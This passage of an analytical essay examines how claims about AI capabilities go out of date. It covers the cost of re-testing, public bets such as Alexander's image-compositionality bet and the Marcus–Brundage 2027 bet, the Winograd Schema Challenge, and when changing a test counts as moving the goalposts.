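| How people trust, learn from or work with AI | Often slowly |

These categories are Iacono's proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether they predict which findings continue to hold. He also rejects any fixed discount for the age of evidence. One 200-day-old model may be one release behind while another is five behind, and a new model may do no better on a task its predecessor had already mastered.

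A single success permanently establishes that an AI system has done a task, but a claim that AI can't do a task may become false at any time. A claim that a particular product can do something may also become false, because an update can remove the ability.

A finding about how to test can stay useful much longer than the scores. Martínez found that GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam depended on which test-takers OpenAI compared it with. Hardly anyone now needs to know that percentile, but the finding is still useful to anyone who reads a new one.

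### The cost of testing again

Repeating the whole test whenever an important new model comes out keeps a claim current, but it is expensive. ARC Prize's best run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000. Five models held the top place on Epoch AI's list between December 2025 and June 2026. Running each of them once on that one benchmark at the same price would have cost about $95,000.

Iacono suggests re-testing only the claims that are both important and likely to change, using a small set of questions chosen in advance. Suppose a model failed 40% of 1,000 questions. Researchers pick 30 of those 1,000 questions at random, and a newer model fails three. Its true failure rate is probably between about 2% and 27%, so the researchers can be fairly confident that the old 40% no longer applies. They would need many more questions to estimate the new rate precisely.

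Iacono recommends including difficult questions and important failures, because those are most likely to change the conclusion. But a re-test made up mainly of old failures favours the new model, a complaint Davis and Marcus made about Alexander's re-test. Choosing the 30 questions at random avoids this bias. Researchers who also want to re-check particular failures should report those results separately.

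It also helps to rerun the old snapshot alongside the new one, with the same harness and in the same week. If both improve, the change probably came from the set-up. Researchers can do this only until the old snapshot is retired, which typically happened about 18 months after publication for the medical papers whose snapshots had a known retirement date.

For the many studies that won't justify even a small re-test, Iacono proposes adding a short note when the journal accepts the paper. The note would list the major models released since the test and the conclusions they might affect. If researchers run new tests, he wants them to publish the results as a dated addition and leave the original figures in place, even if the new results contradict them.

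## Can a test fixed in advance settle the dispute?

People rarely accept a test as fair after its result contradicts their view. Supporters and critics of a claim can avoid this by agreeing on the terms of the test beforehand, often as a bet.

| Agreed beforehand | What this prevents | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The cases | Either side choosing cases after seeing the answers | Cases that represent the ability badly, or that developers train on once they are public |
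| The threshold and the number of tries | Trying until something works, or calling two out of five a win | A threshold much easier or harder than the original claim |
| The deadline | A prediction that is always about to come true | A different result a month later |
| The judge | Each side marking its own case | A judge who is stricter or more lenient than the two sides expected |

The terms also bind only the people who agreed to them.

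### Five pictures

In June 2022, OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, could draw most objects but was bad at *compositionality*, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. Asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside it, it usually drew all the shapes but mixed up their positions. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had just re-tested Marcus's GPT-2 prompts, guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems. A commenter called Vitor thought the problems were much more fundamental and offered to bet.

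Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, prints the terms. On 1 June 2025, they would give the best image generator of the day, chosen by Alexander, five prompts:

- a woman in a library, drawn as stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- a factory scene in oils, with a man "looking at a cat wearing a top hat"
- digital art of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
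- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. If the two men disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

Alexander says the loser would pay $100. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that later judged some of the pictures, puts the stake at $3,000 without giving a source. Alexander's figure is much more likely to be right, because he made the bet and ends his account by asking Vitor for $100.

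These terms were easier to meet than they look. If all the prompts were equally hard, a model that drew one picture in 15 correctly would have had about an even chance of winning, and one that drew one in ten correctly would have had about a 77% chance. The bet therefore tested whether a model could draw such scenes occasionally rather than reliably.

Alexander claimed victory after three months, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had succeeded on the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Google didn't let Imagen draw people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Another Google model, Parti, succeeded on two prompts, and on a third only in its 11th picture. The agreed limit was ten, so Alexander couldn't count that as a win too.

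Alexander's readers objected, so Surge AI asked ten of its raters to judge Imagen's pictures. Nine accepted one of the cat pictures. They split five to five on the best llama, because the "bell" looked like a globe, and none of them accepted the farmer. Surge AI also asked people to describe the pictures without seeing the prompts, which is a good check because someone who knows what a picture should contain is more likely to find it there. Nobody mentioned lipstick or a bell on a tail, and people took the raven's key for a cane, an umbrella or a doughnut. Alexander accepted the verdict and agreed to wait.

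| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

The January 2024 verdict surprised many people. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked forecasters whether a model would satisfy Edwin Chen of Surge AI by the end of 2023. They put the probability at 90%, but the answer was no. Alexander gives a lower figure, 62%, from prediction markets. Chen accepted the cat and the farmer, but the raven still had no key in its mouth and the llama had no bell on its tail. In one picture the fox wore lipstick, but the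 astronaut wasn't exactly holding it. Forecasters had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the models would get.

GPT-4o then got all five right, each on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, though he attributed the basketball's doubtful red to a yellow tint over the whole picture. Five first-try successes are much better than the bet required, and they suggest that GPT-4o could draw these particular scenes correctly at least 55% of the time.

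### What the five pictures show

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. He argued that the five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on pictures made to match them. Within an hour he had found half a dozen other failures. GPT-4o failed four times in a row on a prompt that asked for five figures on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels.

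Marcus is right that five prompts don't establish a general ability, and Alexander invited the criticism by opening his post with the claim that he had bet on AI "mastering" image compositionality. But Marcus makes Alexander sound more confident than he was. The same post shows GPT-4o failing a harder prompt about a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven, and Alexander suggests that the model, like a person, can keep track of only so many details at once.

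Marcus says that GPT-4o did well on prompts people had discussed before and worse on new ones. But his new prompt was also much harder, so the comparison can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty. Suppose a model gets each detail of a picture right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would get a prompt with five details right 59% of the time, so ten tries would almost always produce at least one success. It would get a prompt with ten details right 35% of the time, and fail it four times in a row about 18% of the time. The same model could therefore meet the terms of Alexander's bet and fail Marcus's test.

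The number of details probably isn't the whole explanation, because this imaginary model would get all five of Alexander's prompts right on the first try only about 7% of the time. Either his prompts were familiar or Marcus's were unusually hard for another reason. A five-legged dog, for example, contradicts nearly every picture of a dog that a model could have learned from.

New prompts with ordinary animals and about five details each would help distinguish these explanations. Marcus gives one example that points away from memorisation, a nightclub scene in which GPT-4o correctly put a red basketball on top of a blue frisbee that a scientist was holding. But he doesn't say whether anyone had published that prompt before.

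The result counts most against Vitor, who had called the problem "AI-complete", meaning roughly that solving it would take AI as capable as a person. He accepted the five prompts as a test of that prediction, and a model passed while still failing at other tasks that people find easy. Marcus had stayed out of the bet because he thought it was a bad test, so its outcome doesn't commit him to anything.

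Marcus offered Alexander a new bet that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The bet does not yet define "easy" with a number, so whoever lost could dispute the result.

### Three of five, or eight of ten

Marcus has proposed more specific tests. In 2022, after Elon Musk said he would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029, Marcus listed five things that he expected AI to be unable to do in that year:

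- watch a film and explain what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the tasks. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, raised the stake to half a million dollars. Alexander, quoted on the wiki page *Gary Marcus*, remarked that Metaculus forecasters thought Musk would probably win, but that he hadn't taken the bet.

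In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus on a different list. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. They left out cooking because neither wanted the bet to depend on robots.

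| Task | Usual level | What the judges would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, with its twists and jokes | Ordinary adult | How many mistakes are too many |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Ordinary adult | How far the answers must go beyond the literal text |
| Write biographies and obituaries without inventing anything | Ordinary adult | How many to check |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | Which games, and with what harness |
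| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Expert | How persuasive |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Expert | How long to look for bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | The very best | Whose taste counts |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The very best | Whose taste counts |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | The very best | How much human help is "little" |
| Convert proofs for software to check | The very best | Which 20 papers to use |

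The two men will agree on a panel of judges, who have broad discretion. The judges can count a task as feasible even if nobody has done it, if it would take at most about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The systems may be adapted to a task, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

Marcus and Brundage have already had to amend two tasks. They specified that the biographies and obituaries should match New York Times obituaries in length and quality. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proofs task, they limited it to papers that build on results already in formal libraries. The system must convert 20 out of 20 proofs, which is demanding, since a system with a 95% chance of converting each proof would have only a 36% chance of converting them all.

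By Marcus's own count at the end of 2025, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, no system had solved more than four of the ten tasks, "or maybe any". He didn't list the tasks he had in mind. Taylor checked Marcus's forecast in *2025 in AI predictions* and agreed with it, adding that AI could perhaps pass the reading task.

Results from 2026 are relevant to at least two more tasks. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games from scratch in ARC-AGI-3, although these were small turn-based puzzles, not commercial video games. AI systems also wrote long machine-checked proofs, but that doesn't mean they could convert any 20 papers a judge picked. Neither result is a ruling on the bet, which has more than a year to run.

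Even if AI does all six of the ordinary and expert tasks, Brundage needs two of the last four. Converting proofs looks the most achievable, but he would still need a great book, a great screenplay or a great discovery. Alexander complained, as quoted on the wiki page *Miles Brundage*, that Marcus could claim victory after an AI had made a Nobel-quality discovery, merely because it hadn't written a Pulitzer-quality book. But a system that failed only at the book and the screenplay would score eight, and Brundage would win. Alexander's worry applies only if the system also fails a third task, which is quite likely because several tasks allow no errors.

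Forecasters' expectations depended heavily on the threshold and deadline. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, they gave Brundage a 17% chance. The same page gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's earlier achievements would come to pass before 2030. In purely financial terms, Brundage's odds make sense only for someone at least 91% confident of winning, and both men say the odds reflect Brundage's confidence rather than any doubt on Marcus's part.

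### A sceptic who conceded early

Litt made his own, narrower bet with Tamay Besiroglu in 2025. According to Besiroglu's terms, which Taylor quotes, Litt bet that AI would not be able within five years to produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, for at most $100,000 of computing each. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had conceded, with more than three years left.

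This bet worked better than the others partly because the claim and the test were nearly the same. The claim was about AI's ability to write top-quality number theory papers, and the test was whether it had written one. It also helped that the loser was an expert who could recognise the result. Two other people made Litt the judge of their bet, which Taylor lists as $1,000 on whether Litt will say at the end of 2030 that AI has produced any interesting mathematical research.

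Testing a narrower claim tells us less about general intelligence. Litt's concession is strong evidence about AI's ability in research mathematics, but it doesn't tell us whether a model can follow the plot of a film.

### Scoring many predictions at once

Luck or an oddly strict judge can decide a single bet, so some people score large collections of forecasts instead. The choice of forecasts then matters as much as the choice of test cases.

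Taylor found that predictions about AI in 2025 were mostly too optimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the opposite for the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic.

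Taylor and Todd covered different periods and different forecasters. Taylor warns that her sample favours people who expect dramatic results soon, because they make the notable predictions about next year. Todd scored groups that included the general public. A sceptic could cite Taylor's scores and a supporter could cite Todd's without either misreporting the results.

Marcus gave himself 16 out of 17 for his most confident predictions about 2025. Some of these are easy to check, but others, such as whether GPT-5 was "underwhelming", depend on who is marking. A good score is also weak evidence of forecasting skill if nearly everyone expected the same things, so it should be compared with what other forecasters predicted on the same questions.

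### How criteria age

Terms that seem precise can become impossible to apply. In 2020 Metaculus asked when the first "weakly general" AI would appear, and required one system to pass four tests:

- hold a conversation well enough to win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about pronouns
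- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

Nobody holds the Loebner contest any more. A model trained on most of the public web has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so a strict reading of the question would disqualify it however good it was at mathematics. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick posted that only the Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, was left, according to Blockchain News. Specialised programs had mastered the game years earlier, but the question requires one system to pass all four tests. Developers have little reason to teach a chatbot the game, so the lack of a success may reflect their lack of interest as much as a lack of ability in the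 models. Marcus and Brundage avoided this problem by letting their judges count what is feasible, not just what has been done.

Besiroglu had also taken the sceptical side of an earlier bet, with Matthew Barnett. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* quotes some of the bet's milestones, including a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Gema and colleagues later found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions they checked, and a flawed answer key can keep even an excellent model below 80% on one subject.

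*Hurtling through 2026* describes a different difficulty in reviewing tasks set for that year. One task was for AI to make a decent visual novel, a simple story game, from a one-paragraph description. Several games on sale are presented as almost entirely the work of AI, but *Hurtling through 2026* suspects that people did much more than write one paragraph. The terms said what the result should look like, but nobody could see how the games had been made.

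### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Some tests age because systems pass them without convincing the people who wrote them. In 2011, Hector Levesque proposed a test made of paired sentences, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "big". The system has to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Levesque named the test after the AI researcher Terry Winograd. In a 2012 paper with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, he argued that a system that did well would very probably be doing something we would call thinking in a person.

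Programs entered in a 2016 contest did little better than guessing. By 2019, language models with extra training on similar puzzles scored above 90%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis, Morgenstern, Marcus and others later accepted that the systems had beaten the test, but not that they had acquired common sense.

The 2012 paper makes it harder to judge whether this is a case of moving the goalposts, as it appears to be. The paper had already warned that some sentences would be useless as tests. For example, a program could work out that a racecar, and not a school bus, was "going so fast" just because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The later complaint about word associations was therefore not new.

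But Levesque and his colleagues had also expected that careful writers could produce schemas that statistics from large collections of text wouldn't be enough to solve, and this turned out to be wrong. Either the models had some common sense or the test needed much less of it than the researchers had thought. They chose the second explanation, which is reasonable, but it should have made them less confident about which tasks need common sense.

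### When is it moving the goalposts?

Chen and colleagues accused some sceptics of moving the goalposts, but there can be good reasons to change a test. If a school finds that pupils can pass its French exam by memorising ten sentences, it should write a better exam, even if some pupils have already passed the old one.

The most useful sign that a test should be replaced is independent evidence that it measured something narrower than intended. When BERT still did well on an argument test after researchers had removed the arguments, they had a good reason to replace the test. Saying only that the model "doesn't really understand" gives no such reason. People should also be able to pass the new test under the same conditions, since otherwise it isn't a better measure of an ability that people have and the machine lacks.

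A critic's concessions also matter, because others can hold the critic to them. Marcus conceded that Alexander had won and that GPT-4o was much better than DALL-E 2. A critic who responds to every success by saying that it was never important makes no such concessions. It helps if critics name the next test before any system has taken it.

Taylor provides a good example of how to concede. In 2023 she considered a prompt asking for a 20-word sequence with a particular pattern of repeated words. She wouldn't have been surprised if AI solved it by 2025, but she expected a similar task that was easy for people to remain unsolved. Because her prediction covered variants, a developer couldn't have proved it wrong by training only on the famous prompt. In her review she marked herself wrong and wrote that she had underestimated progress.

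Supporters also change the terms of their predictions, usually the date. In 2024 Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, a prediction Taylor judges mostly false. In 2025 Musk said that "digital superintelligence" might arrive that year and, if not, the next year "for sure". Alexander changed his terms to a lesser degree when he claimed victory early, relaxing the standard for a farmer after seeing the picture. Unlike Musk, he had agreed to terms that other people could hold him to.

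### A test with no fixed questions

François Chollet has proposed a criterion that can't go out of date in the same way. In December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored highly on his first ARC test, he said that AGI will have arrived once nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

By this standard, ARC Prize isn't moving the goalposts when it writes another test after models have passed the last one, as they did with ARC-AGI-2. The criterion is whether ARC Prize can still write such a test. Marcus makes a similar point when he says failures will be much harder to find once AGI is here.

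One agreed example of a task that is easy for people but hard for AI is enough to show that the criterion hasn't been met. Nobody can prove that it has been met, because a failed search for such tasks might only mean that people didn't look hard enough. "Easy" and "hard" also need definitions, since people didn't finish most of their attempts at the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. And a critic could use a single odd weakness, such as trouble with five-legged dogs, to argue indefinitely that the criterion hasn't been met, even if AI did nearly everything else better than people.

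A measurable version would track how much work it takes to find a failure. Suppose that 20 people who don't work for an AI company each write ten new tasks without trying them on a model. The organisers keep every task that at least eight out of ten ordinary adults solve, then give them all to the best current models, with the harness and number of tries fixed beforehand. They publish the models' failure rate across all the kept tasks, including those that both people and models found easy.

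They could repeat this each year with new writers. A fall from 40% to 2% would mean such tasks were becoming rare, even if Marcus could still find one. Marcus found half a dozen failures in GPT-4o in less than an hour. He and Alexander could agree now on how many hours a search in December 2027 would have to take for such failures to no longer count as easy to find.
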